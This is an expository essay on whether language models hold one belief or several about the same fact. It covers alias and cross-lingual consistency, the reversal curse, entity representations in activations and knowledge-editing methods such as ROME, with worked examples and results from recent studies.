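Suppose a researcher asks a model where Mark Twain was born, then asks the same question using his real name, Samuel Clemens. Each way of telling beliefs apart leads to a different prediction. If we sort beliefs by referent, the model has one belief about the man's birthplace, so it should give the same answer both times, apart from occasional failures to elicit the belief. If we sort by inferential role, different answers are evidence of two beliefs, and the difference should carry over to other questions that depend on the birthplace. If we sort by files, the answers should differ mainly when the names lead to separate files, and then many facts about the man should be missing together under one of the names.

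Philosophers devised these rules to count beliefs, not to predict what a network will do, so the rules give only loose predictions. Every rule allows for some failures, so we need to know how common the failures are and whether they come from the way a model stores facts or from something simpler, such as the model never having learned the name.

### One fact, several Wikipedia titles

Wikipedia gives each subject one main article and redirects other titles to it, so someone who looks up "NYT" lands on "The New York Times". Editors label many of these redirects by kind, for example as initialisms, birth names or misspellings. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* uses them to build a test called RedirectQA. For each fact taken from the database Wikidata, such as a musician's occupation, the test has one question that uses the article's title and others that use the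 redirects, all with the same correct answer.

The team kept 33 kinds of redirect and sorted them into three groups: alternative names and abbreviations (such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder), spelling variants ("Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy), and typical errors ("Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo). The test has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question uses a title and the other uses a redirect.

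The test covered thirteen models. Ten came from the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families, whose training text researchers can search, and the others were Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. All thirteen got some facts right under one name and wrong under another. Pythia-12B answered that David Guetta is a DJ but that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. Sometimes the alternative name worked better, as when the same model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", his other name.

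Answers changed least between spelling variants and most between alternative names, and typical errors usually fell in between. Initialisms were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often keep some words of the title. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. The pattern was much the same when the team reworded the questions.

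The clearest numbers come from a pilot study with Pythia-12B, in which the model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. This figure makes the model look more consistent than it is, because the other pairs include 6,775 in which it was wrong both times. Of the 7,106 pairs in which it answered correctly under the article's title, it failed under the redirect in 2,821, or about 40%. This is the better measure of how often a fact available under one name is unavailable under another.

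Pythia-12B is an old and weak model, and today's models probably do much better with famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that the three models it tested recognised nearly all the public figures in its sample and reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the right people. This is good evidence about misspellings, but little evidence about pseudonyms or obscure people.

When a model gets a question wrong after a name is swapped, the cause can also be awkward wording rather than the name itself. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that the fluency of the whole question mattered more than how the subject's name was phrased, which had no significant effect. Anyone who swaps names in a question should check that the new question still reads naturally.

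### How often a name appears

If a model learned its facts separately for each name, text about "Mark Twain" would not help it answer questions about "Samuel Clemens". RedirectQA tested this by searching the training text of the ten documented models and counting how often each name appeared and how often the person or thing appeared under any name.

The two counts tend to rise together, so the team used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third predicts. For Pythia-12B, the correlations with accuracy were:

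| Name in the question | Count under all names, allowing for this name's count | Count under this name, allowing for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Redirect | 0.146 | 0.064 |

The total count mattered in all ten models, whichever kind of name the question used. For redirects, the count for the particular name also mattered in eight of the ten. The team concludes that factual memory is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant". Text that uses other names seems to help a model learn a fact, but changing the name can still make the model fail to recall it.

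This is a reasonable reading, but the correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation. The correlations also don't show that the names share one record. People who appear often in the training text probably also appear more often in passages that give both their names, and such passages would help a model link two separate records as much as merge them.

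The team also asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same thing, with questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It affirmed only 33% of the true identities and rejected 71% of the false ones, an average of 52%, which is barely better than chance. Even for spelling variants, where facts carried over best, it affirmed only about 31%. So a model may use a fact under two spellings without being able to confirm that they name the same thing. This fits Campbell's point that beliefs can combine without a further premise about identity. But Pythia-12B may simply be bad at yes-or-no questions, since its accuracy was so close to chance.

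### Where mentions lie inside the network

RedirectQA tests only a model's answers. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines activations to see whether a model represents different mentions of one thing in similar ways. The paper distinguishes two difficulties. A mention is ambiguous when it could refer to several things, as "Oxford" could mean the city or the university. Mentions are variable when people use very different names for the same thing, as with Twain and Clemens.

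They took about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 people, places and other things, labeled with what each mention refers to. They gave each model every sentence twice in a row, so that it had already processed the words after the name when it reached the name again. They saved the activation vector at the last token of the name's second appearance and reduced it to 20 numbers.

To score the result, let $C_e$ be the set of vectors for mentions of a thing $e$. The team averages the vectors in each set, then puts every vector into the group whose average is nearest. Let $K_e$ be the group around the average for $e$, and $N$ the total number of vectors. Then

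$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_{e'} |K_e \cap C_{e'}| \qquad \text{Inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e |K_e \cap C_e|$$

Purity is the share of vectors that are about the most common thing in their group. Inverse purity is the share that are in the group for the thing they are about. The overall score, F1, is twice the product of purity and inverse purity, divided by their sum.

Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Twain and three of his brother, Orion Clemens, and that each vector is a single number. Six mentions of "Mark Twain" lie at 0, four of "Samuel Clemens" at 10, and three of "Orion Clemens" at 11. Twain's average is 4 and Orion's is 11. Each mention joins the group with the nearest average, so the six at 0 go in Twain's group and the four at 10 go in Orion's. Orion's group then holds four mentions of Twain and three of Orion, which makes Twain its most common member.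 Purity is $(6+4)/13 = 0.77$, inverse purity is $(6+3)/13 = 0.69$, and F1 is about 0.73. The score is below 1 because the model's vectors for "Samuel Clemens" are closer to his brother's average than to his own.

Sakata and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model's best layer scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous mentions and between 0.66 and 0.8 on variable ones, averaging roughly over easy and hard cases. Random vectors and an older method that gives each word one fixed vector scored much lower. In Llama 2 7B, the score for variable mentions rose from 0.30 before the first layer to 0.81 by the eighth, so the model was doing much more than matching spellings. Its F1 was still only about 0.5 for things whose names had almost nothing in common, such as the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

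With only 20 numbers per vector, Llama 2 7B scored 0.90, just 3% below its score with all 4,096. A linear classifier could also identify which thing a vector was about, with an F1 of around 0.9. Both methods worked best about a fifth of the way through the layers. The information about who or what a name stands for therefore seems to occupy a small subspace (a small set of directions) in the early layers.

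However, the team found the 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to pick the directions that best separate the groups. As with a probe, the result shows that such directions exist but not that the model uses them. The fixed word vectors went through the same procedure and scored worse, so the method alone can't explain the result.

Two further experiments bear on whether the models use these vectors. The team asked Llama 2 7B when each of 40 organisations was founded and where it had its headquarters, using different names for the same organisation. Half the organisations had names that were similar to each other, and half had very different names. On average, 71% of the answers agreed across an organisation's names when the names were similar, but only 39% when they were very different. The very different names may also have been rarer, so confused vectors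 may not be the cause. The team then inserted the vector for a mention of, say, San Diego into a prompt that asked whether it stood for San Diego or San Francisco. Llama 2 13B chose correctly up to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Success correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well a thing's vectors were separated from those of other things.

Clustering is evidence that a model has identified Twain, but believing that he piloted steamboats also requires connecting him to steamboats. Two vectors can match in the 20 dimensions that identify Twain but differ in others that later layers use to retrieve facts. Vectors can also be far apart and still give access to the same knowledge, as the learned vectors for code names did. The score also depends on who else is in the data. If we leave Orion out of the example, all ten mentions of Twain fall into one group, although the model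 hasn't changed.

### Descriptions and languages

Names are only one way of presenting a thing. In *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes built a test on Frege's idea that one meaning can have several modes of presentation. They asked GPT-3.5 equivalent questions in five languages and in paraphrase, and its answers were often inconsistent.

Wording within one language seems to matter much less for models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and on more natural versions of them. They found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. Replacing "Mark Twain" with "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*" is a bigger change, because the model must first work out who that was. Models failed at this kind of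 two-step recall in the two-hop experiment, so a failure under a description is weaker evidence of separate beliefs than a failure under a name.

Asking a question in another language changes both the name and the words around it. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a model that correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not when asked in English or Swahili. To study this systematically, researchers often use ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Translators put each question into eleven other languages. A model most likely learned the fact in the original language, so its answers in the other languages show how much of that knowledge carries over.

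Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran ECLeKTic and two reasoning benchmarks on 20 models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each question ten times in each language. If $s$ is the share of correct answers in the original language and $t$ the average share in the others, they fit the line

$$t = ms$$

and use the slope $m$ as the transfer score. A score of 1 means that nothing is lost. This separates knowing more from transferring more. The larger version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS answered 25.4% of the translated questions correctly and the smaller version 18.0%, yet both had a transfer score of about 0.82. The larger model knew more facts but carried over the same share of them.

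Newer models had clearly improved on mathematics and general reasoning, where transfer was close to perfect, but the team found no such progress on ECLeKTic. Script also made a difference only on ECLeKTic, where the average score across models was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't. A model has to recognise a person's name to recall a fact about them, whereas a sum is the same problem in any script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found something similar in five reasoning models. Sharing a script added 12 to 13 percentage points to accuracy, while belonging to the same language family made no measurable difference.

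These studies have to assume that the models learned each fact in only one language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts. They then gave it five possible answers for each fact, in both languages.

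The model chose correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong, so some knowledge had carried over. The original English model showed almost no gap, at 27.5% and 24.1%. When the team left the Persian text intact, the 39.9% figure rose to 59.7%, so Persian sentences about the subjects had added a great deal. Deleting a similar amount of other text made no difference. The model had only 572 million parameters, and larger models may transfer more.

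Researchers have also looked inside the network for representations shared between languages, often with sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by nine or more languages lie mostly in the early to middle layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that languages partly share the features associated with toxic text, and that related languages share more of them.

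Shared features don't show that a model has the same beliefs in different languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features most consistently shared across languages just before a model answered maths problems. They responded to punctuation, to the verb that introduces the answer, and to the start of a new step. Two languages could have thousands of features like these in common even if the model's facts about Rashed Al Shashai were separate in each.

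### Three explanations of a failure

Suppose a model correctly answers that Twain piloted steamboats but gets the question wrong when it uses the name "Clemens". There are at least three possible reasons. The model may store information about a man called Clemens, but none about steamboats. It may store the steamboat fact under "Clemens" but not retrieve it in response to the question. Or the name "Clemens" may lead to no information about the man, or to information about somebody else.

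These explanations lead to different counts of beliefs. If the model doesn't recognise the name "Clemens", it has a confident belief about Twain but no doubtful belief about Clemens, and a low probability in the thought log would only record a guess. If the model stores the fact but doesn't retrieve it, the log should list the fact as a dispositional belief that this question didn't activate.

There is some evidence for each. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through training and found that how often a fact appeared in the training text largely explained whether the model could recall it in a given language. This suggests that many missing facts were never stored, although rare facts could also be stored but hard to retrieve.

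Calderon and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it more than half the time without reasoning first. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, but could recall only 63.3% of those without reasoning. A long passage may help a model guess an answer it never learned, so the percentages of stored facts could be somewhat too high. The study shows that recall failures are common, but it didn't vary the names, so it doesn't show that they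 explain failures under an alias.

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined models' wrong answers. They argue that a model's answers should be unrelated to the truth if it has no access to a fact, but scatter around the truth if it has weak access. When asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years that averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. The team then pooled ten answers to each question in each language. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the pooled answers in other languages became indistinguishable, by the team's measure, from those in the original language. This favours weak access. But a model that had never heard of Kreeda Bharti might also guess a year in the late twentieth century, so closeness to the right date is weaker evidence of access than it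 seems.

Bandarkar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models fail to recognise some names. They made each model begin its reasoning with the name in its original language. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they were the same. In the largest Qwen3 model, it closed more than a third of the gap between the two kinds of question. Names are clearly part of the problem, but supplying the original name would help just as much if the model recognised the translated name but had stored the fact only under the original.

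Becoming familiar with a name isn't enough, either. In another version of the experiment, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted Persian sentences with neutral ones that contained the subjects' names but none of the facts. Accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that the model may have built a shallow representation of each subject, connected only to Persian. In terms of files, it would have opened a new file under the Persian name without linking it to the English one, much as Peter did with his second Paderewski. The repetitive sentences may also have made the model worse in general.

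Switching languages can cause a kind of error that switching names within one language doesn't. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes a model whose middle layers had reached the correct answer, "Ottawa", but whose final answer, in Chinese, was "Toronto". The model had recognised the name and retrieved the fact, but made an error when converting the answer into Chinese. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found this kind of error and also cases in which the model never formed the right answer internally.

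A researcher could separate the three explanations for "Clemens" with the following tests:

| Test | Not stored under "Clemens" | Stored but not reached | Name not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for other facts about Clemens | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Give a passage about Clemens that leads up to the fact | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| State that Clemens is Twain, then ask | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

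Telling the model who Clemens was helps in all three cases, provided that the model knows the fact about Twain, so only the other two tests can distinguish the cases. The passage must not contain "Twain" or mention *Huckleberry Finn*, or the model could identify him without the name "Clemens".

With an ordinary model, the researcher can't be sure what was in the training text. She could get around this by training three copies of a model on text about an invented novelist, Ada Holm, who publishes as R. Pell. The first copy is trained on text that mentions Holm's beekeeping under both names. The second is trained on text that mentions the beekeeping only under "Holm", but gives other facts under "Pell". The third is trained on text that never includes the name "Pell". When a copy fails to answer whether Pell keeps bees, the researcher knows what its training text contained, so she can check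 whether the tests in the table give the right explanation. If they do, she can trust them more on models whose training text she hasn't seen.

### Reasoning before answering

Models can often recall facts they would otherwise miss if they reason before answering. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. So reasoning seems mainly to help models recall facts they have already stored. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still failed on 11 to 12% of the facts.

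Reasoning might help a model recall facts under a different name by letting it write down that Clemens was Twain and then use what it knows about Twain. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can also help when it has no content. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% without any reasoning, apparently because the extra tokens let it do more computation. Listing related facts helped further. For example, the model at first failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but succeeded after listing the kings before him.

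This complicates the test for whether files are merged, linked or separate. The test treats success after written reasoning as a sign that the model needed the identity as a premise, but the model may only have needed more computation. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with filler of the same length in place of the reasoning. If the model does as well with the filler, the test gives no evidence that it used the identity.

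Reasoning narrows the gap between languages but doesn't close it. Bajpai and colleagues found that reasoning improved transfer on every benchmark, including ECLeKTic. Their Gemini models usually reasoned 15 to 20% longer when the question wasn't in the original language, though the team never saw them translate a whole question into English first. Bandarkar and colleagues tested five models that reasoned before answering, nearly always in English, and all five still did worse across scripts. Training on a few hundred examples of how names change between alphabets raised one model's ECLeKTic score only slightly, from 18.1% to 18.9%.

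Searching across many languages helps more. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 38.4% when the model worked only in the question's language to 50.6% when it combined results from many languages. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, but it also suggests that the model had much of the missing knowledge and could reach it in another language. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and later models may have smaller gaps.

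Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's final answers were correct when its reasoning contained only true statements, compared with 26.4% when at least one statement was false. Question difficulty explains part of this difference, but some of it remained when they compared answers to the same question. When reasoning about names, a model may confuse two people. If it wrongly writes that Clemens was Orion, it may then recall true facts about Orion and give them as facts about Twain.

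## One fact or two: reversed statements and edited facts

If Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, then Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith. Unlike the sentences about Twain and Clemens, these two use the same names, and only the order differs. Anyone who sorts beliefs by referent will count one belief here, because both sentences concern the same two people and the same marriage. (This treats "wife of" and "husband of" as one relation described from its two ends, and takes for granted that Tom is a man and Mary a woman.)

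In people, the two sentences also have almost the same role, since anyone who accepts one will accept the other as soon as the question comes up. But a language model may answer correctly when asked for Tom's wife and fail when asked for Mary's husband. If we sort beliefs by role, such a model has one belief and lacks the other. We can picture this failure using mental files. Goodman asked where a thinker would file a belief about two people, and a model that stored the marriage only in Tom's file would have no record of it in Mary's.

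### Facts learned in one order

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models do fail in this way. The researchers trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

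The team also found that, when the model saw the description, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Weak access to the fact should have raised that probability at least a little, so the model seems to lack the belief rather than hold one that the question failed to elicit. Including other facts in both orders in the training data might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, but it didn't help.

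Questions about real people gave a similar result. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to identify Cruise as Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid discussing private individuals. GPT-4 is also an old model, but asking a current one about Pfeiffer would prove little, since papers on the reversal curse have now printed the fact in both orders.

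The usual explanation starts from how these models learn. A standard language model computes the probability of a text from left to right:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training on "Tom's wife is Mary" raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom's wife is". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this doesn't directly reinforce predicting "Tom" from a text that contains "Mary".

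The failure goes away when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reliably reverse a sentence given in its prompt. Attention can then use either name to find the other, because both are in the text. Counted by role, a model can therefore have one belief about the marriage when a user has just stated it, but only half of that belief when the fact comes from the weights. Written reasoning could help by copying the fact from the weights into the text, but a model that starts from Mary has to generate Tom's name before it can recall who his wife is.

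### Concepts without names

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that this was not a limit on what such networks can learn. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on facts built from six made-up relations, each with its reverse, and two groups of made-up entities. The training data gave both directions of every fact for the learning group but only one direction of each fact for the test group, and the network had to supply the other.

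In their first experiment, there were no names. Each entity and each relation had its own embedding, a vector that training could adjust. The network scored candidates for each answer, and Wang and Sun measured the mean reciprocal rank. If the right answer to question $i$ comes in place $r_i$, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, and mostly scored higher when the learning group was larger.

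Then Wang and Sun gave every entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and let ten entities share each token. Transformers trained to predict these tokens in the usual way got 0.0% of the reversed questions right, regardless of depth. Transformers can learn the rule for reversing facts, but something goes wrong somewhere between the names and the concepts.

Wang and Sun propose two causes, the first of which they call inconsistency. When a network reads "Tom Smith" at the start of a sentence, its lower layers build a representation of him. When it is about to produce "Tom Smith" as an answer, its upper layers build another. Ordinary training doesn't make the two match, so what the network learns about Tom as an answer may be unavailable when it reads about him as a subject. This is close to a Frege case with only one name, because the network doesn't treat the two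 representations as being of the same man.

### How learning about one person disturbs another

They call the other cause entanglement. It is the opposite problem, a failure to keep different concepts apart, and it follows from a short calculation about the layer that finishes building a concept from a name.

Suppose this layer has hidden units, and unit $i$ contributes the vector $v_i$ whenever it is active. The name of concept $a$ activates unit $i$ to degree $\alpha_i$, and the name of concept $b$ activates it to degree $\beta_i$. The two representations are

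$$a=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i \qquad\qquad b=\sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

Training can't move $a$ directly. It can only adjust the vectors $v_i$, which both concepts use. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with respect to $a$, so that moving $a$ along $-g_a$ reduces the error fastest, and let $g_b$ be the same for $b$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $v_i$ is

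$$\alpha_i\,g_a+\beta_i\,g_b$$

A training step of size $\eta$ changes each $v_i$ by $-\eta$ times this quantity. Adding up the changes with the weights $\alpha_i$ gives the change in $a$:

$$\Delta a=-\eta\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^2\Big)g_a-\eta\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\beta_i\Big)g_b$$

The term with $g_a$ moves $a$ in the direction that would reduce the error. The term with $g_b$ moves $a$ in the direction that $b$ would have to move to reduce the error, by an amount that depends on how much the two names activate the same units.

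Take Mary Stone and Mary Jones, and imagine just three units, for "Mary", "Stone" and "Jones". Mary Stone's activations are $\alpha=(1,1,0)$ and Mary Jones's are $\beta=(1,0,1)$, so $\sum\alpha_i^2=2$ and $\sum\alpha_i\beta_i=1$. Let the step size be 0.1. Suppose the error would fall if Mary Stone's representation moved along $(1,0)$ and Mary Jones's along $(0,1)$. Then

$$\Delta a = 0.1\,\big[\,2\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1)\,\big]=(0.2,\ 0.1)$$

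A third of this movement is unrelated to Mary Stone. If Mary Jones's representation had to move along $(-1,0)$ instead, Mary Stone's would move by $(0.1, 0)$, half the $(0.2, 0)$ it would move with no shared units.

The calculation covers one layer, holds the activations fixed and leaves out some terms, but Wang and Sun expect the distortion to build up over many layers. They are concerned that a coincidence in naming affects what the network learns about two unrelated women. They don't object to shared structure in general, which can make storage more efficient.

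### Networks that can turn facts around

Wang and Sun tested these ideas by changing the networks. To reduce inconsistency, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts the representation of the answer instead of its tokens. Training rewards the network when its prediction is closer to the right concept than to others in the same batch. An entity's representation as an answer then has to match its representation as a subject.

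The redesigned networks could reverse facts, but their score fell from 0.86 in the shallowest to 0.23 in the deepest, as we would expect if entanglement builds up over layers. The score also fell as more entities shared each name token. With 20 entities per token, it was almost zero in some deeper networks.

Making the network wider helped a little, but replacing part of it with a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own embedding, helped a great deal. Extra capacity doesn't explain the difference, since the wide network had nearly as many parameters in that part (61.1 million against 61.4 million). But a memory layer didn't help an ordinary transformer that still predicted tokens, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle.

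A network that can reverse facts can also chain them together as it learns. Wang and Sun trained a redesigned network of this kind on arithmetic puzzles with about 400 to 6,500 facts each, and gave o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro the facts in their prompts. The trained network did better, and the other two lost more accuracy as the puzzles grew. Those are 2025 models, but the result suggests that facts in a prompt aren't always easier to combine than facts in the weights.

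Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built a lot in by hand. They had to know where in the network the concepts would form, and the memory layer works because every name in their data belongs to exactly one entity. They note that the layer would hinder learning where there are synonyms. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" would get separate embeddings, so the network would have to learn everything about the man twice or link the two afterwards. The two men called Barry Smith would share one embedding. The change that helps a network treat a fact and its reverse as one fact would therefore make it worse at recognising one man under two names.

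### Whether the repairs leave one record

Changing how models are trained can reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards with names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in missing words anywhere in a text.

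Wang and Sun object that such methods avoid the real difficulty, because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one piece. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence inside the network. They compared ordinary training with two methods that hide words and have the model restore them. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, ordinary training gave accuracy near zero, while the two methods gave 86.4% and 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, so each success required some practice at predicting Tom from Mary.

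They then compared activations just before the model answered. If the model had a single record of the marriage, the states for "Tom's wife is" and "Mary's husband is" should be closer to each other than to states for unrelated facts, but the two stayed far apart. The team also trained a linear classifier to detect whether a shift in activations went from a fact to its reverse or to a different fact. For one method, the classifier couldn't tell reversals from shifts to unrelated facts, and for the other, it confused them with shifts to other facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries.

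This is suggestive, but we should expect some distance between the two states however the model stores the fact, because one is about to produce "Mary" and the other "Tom". The team also acknowledges that the classifier could detect only linear relations. The experiments with code names showed that very different vectors can give access to the same knowledge. Still, a researcher who saw only the improved answers would have no reason to suspect two entries.

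Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a model to reverse facts without showing it any in reverse. They paired names at random to make 100 couples and trained a small Llama model on three kinds of statement:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

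Only the first statement is informative. The model then named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, compared with almost never when it had learned only that Alice's husband is Bob.

The recipe turns reversal into a problem about two ways of referring to one man, "Alice's husband" and "Bob". Both go with the name Bob, and the model learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. To answer the question, it has to apply this to "Bob" too. By the test for mental files, it did so about half the time.

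The model didn't reliably learn to reverse facts, and the wording mattered more than it should have. When the team replaced the middle statement with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse facts. With names one token long, it got nearly 100% right, and with names three tokens long, about 10%. In some cases it learned to copy the last name it had seen and answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Someone who sorts beliefs by referent, or by sets of possible worlds, can't explain why trivial truths make this difference, or why one works and another fails.

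### The same fact as a statement and as an answer

Turning a statement into a question can cause a similar failure even when the order of the names stays the same. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on short biographies of 10,000 invented people, and on questions and answers about half of them. The model answered 35.9% of questions about the other half correctly when the biographies came first in training and the questions afterwards, and 74.7% when the two were mixed throughout.

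Both versions could still complete at least 97% of the biographies, so the difference wasn't due to forgetting. In the version trained in two stages, accuracy fell from 78.9% for the birth date, which came at the start of each biography, to 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth. The team also trained probes to read the answers from activations. A probe trained on questions transferred to the biographies much better after mixed training. When the team shortened the biography to the one relevant sentence, most of the gap closed in both versions, so the difficulty apparently came from the long text before a fact and not from the grammar of questions.

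The two-stage model can state the fact but can't use it in an answer. A single fact that is stored but not retrieved fits the evidence better than two beliefs, because the probes show similar information in both settings once the biography is short. The order of training determined whether the model could retrieve the fact, and a researcher who tested only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what such models can do.

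### Changing one state to see whether the other changes

In the experiments described so far, researchers taught a model something new and checked which of its answers reflected it. They can also change a fact that the model already has. If two apparent states are one belief, changing one changes the other. Suppose a model has learned that Tom's wife is Mary, and researchers change the wife to Anna. If the model then answers "Anna" when asked for Tom's wife, but still answers "Tom" when asked for Mary's husband, there seem to have been two states.

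The best-known tools for this are locate-and-edit methods. They begin with causal tracing, which *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes as swapping or removing activations at different layers and measuring how much the model's answer changes. The layers with the largest effect are the most likely to hold the fact. Kevin Meng's group, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, developed a method called ROME that rewrites the weights of one such layer. Their later version, MEMIT, edits many facts at once.

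ROME treats the layer as a memory. The name "Tom" produces a vector $k$, the key, and the layer's weights $W$ turn it into a value $Wk$, which later layers use to produce the answer. The editor wants a new value $v^*$. In its simplest form, which leaves out a correction that ROME makes to protect other facts, the edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying by $k$ shows that $W'k=v^*$, as intended. For any other key $k'$, the value changes by

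$$W'k'-Wk'=\frac{k^{\top}k'}{k^{\top}k}\,(v^*-Wk)$$

The fraction measures the overlap between the keys, as in Wang and Sun's calculation. With the activations from that example, $k=(1,1,0)$ and $k'=(1,0,1)$, it is one half, so an edit to Mary Stone would also apply to Mary Jones at half strength. An alias gets the edit only if earlier layers have given it a similar key. A question about Mary's husband uses Mary's key, so an edit made at Tom's key would barely change the answer.

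### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to check what else changes after an edit. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should also list Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name. It should also list Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, because the sibling relation holds in both directions.

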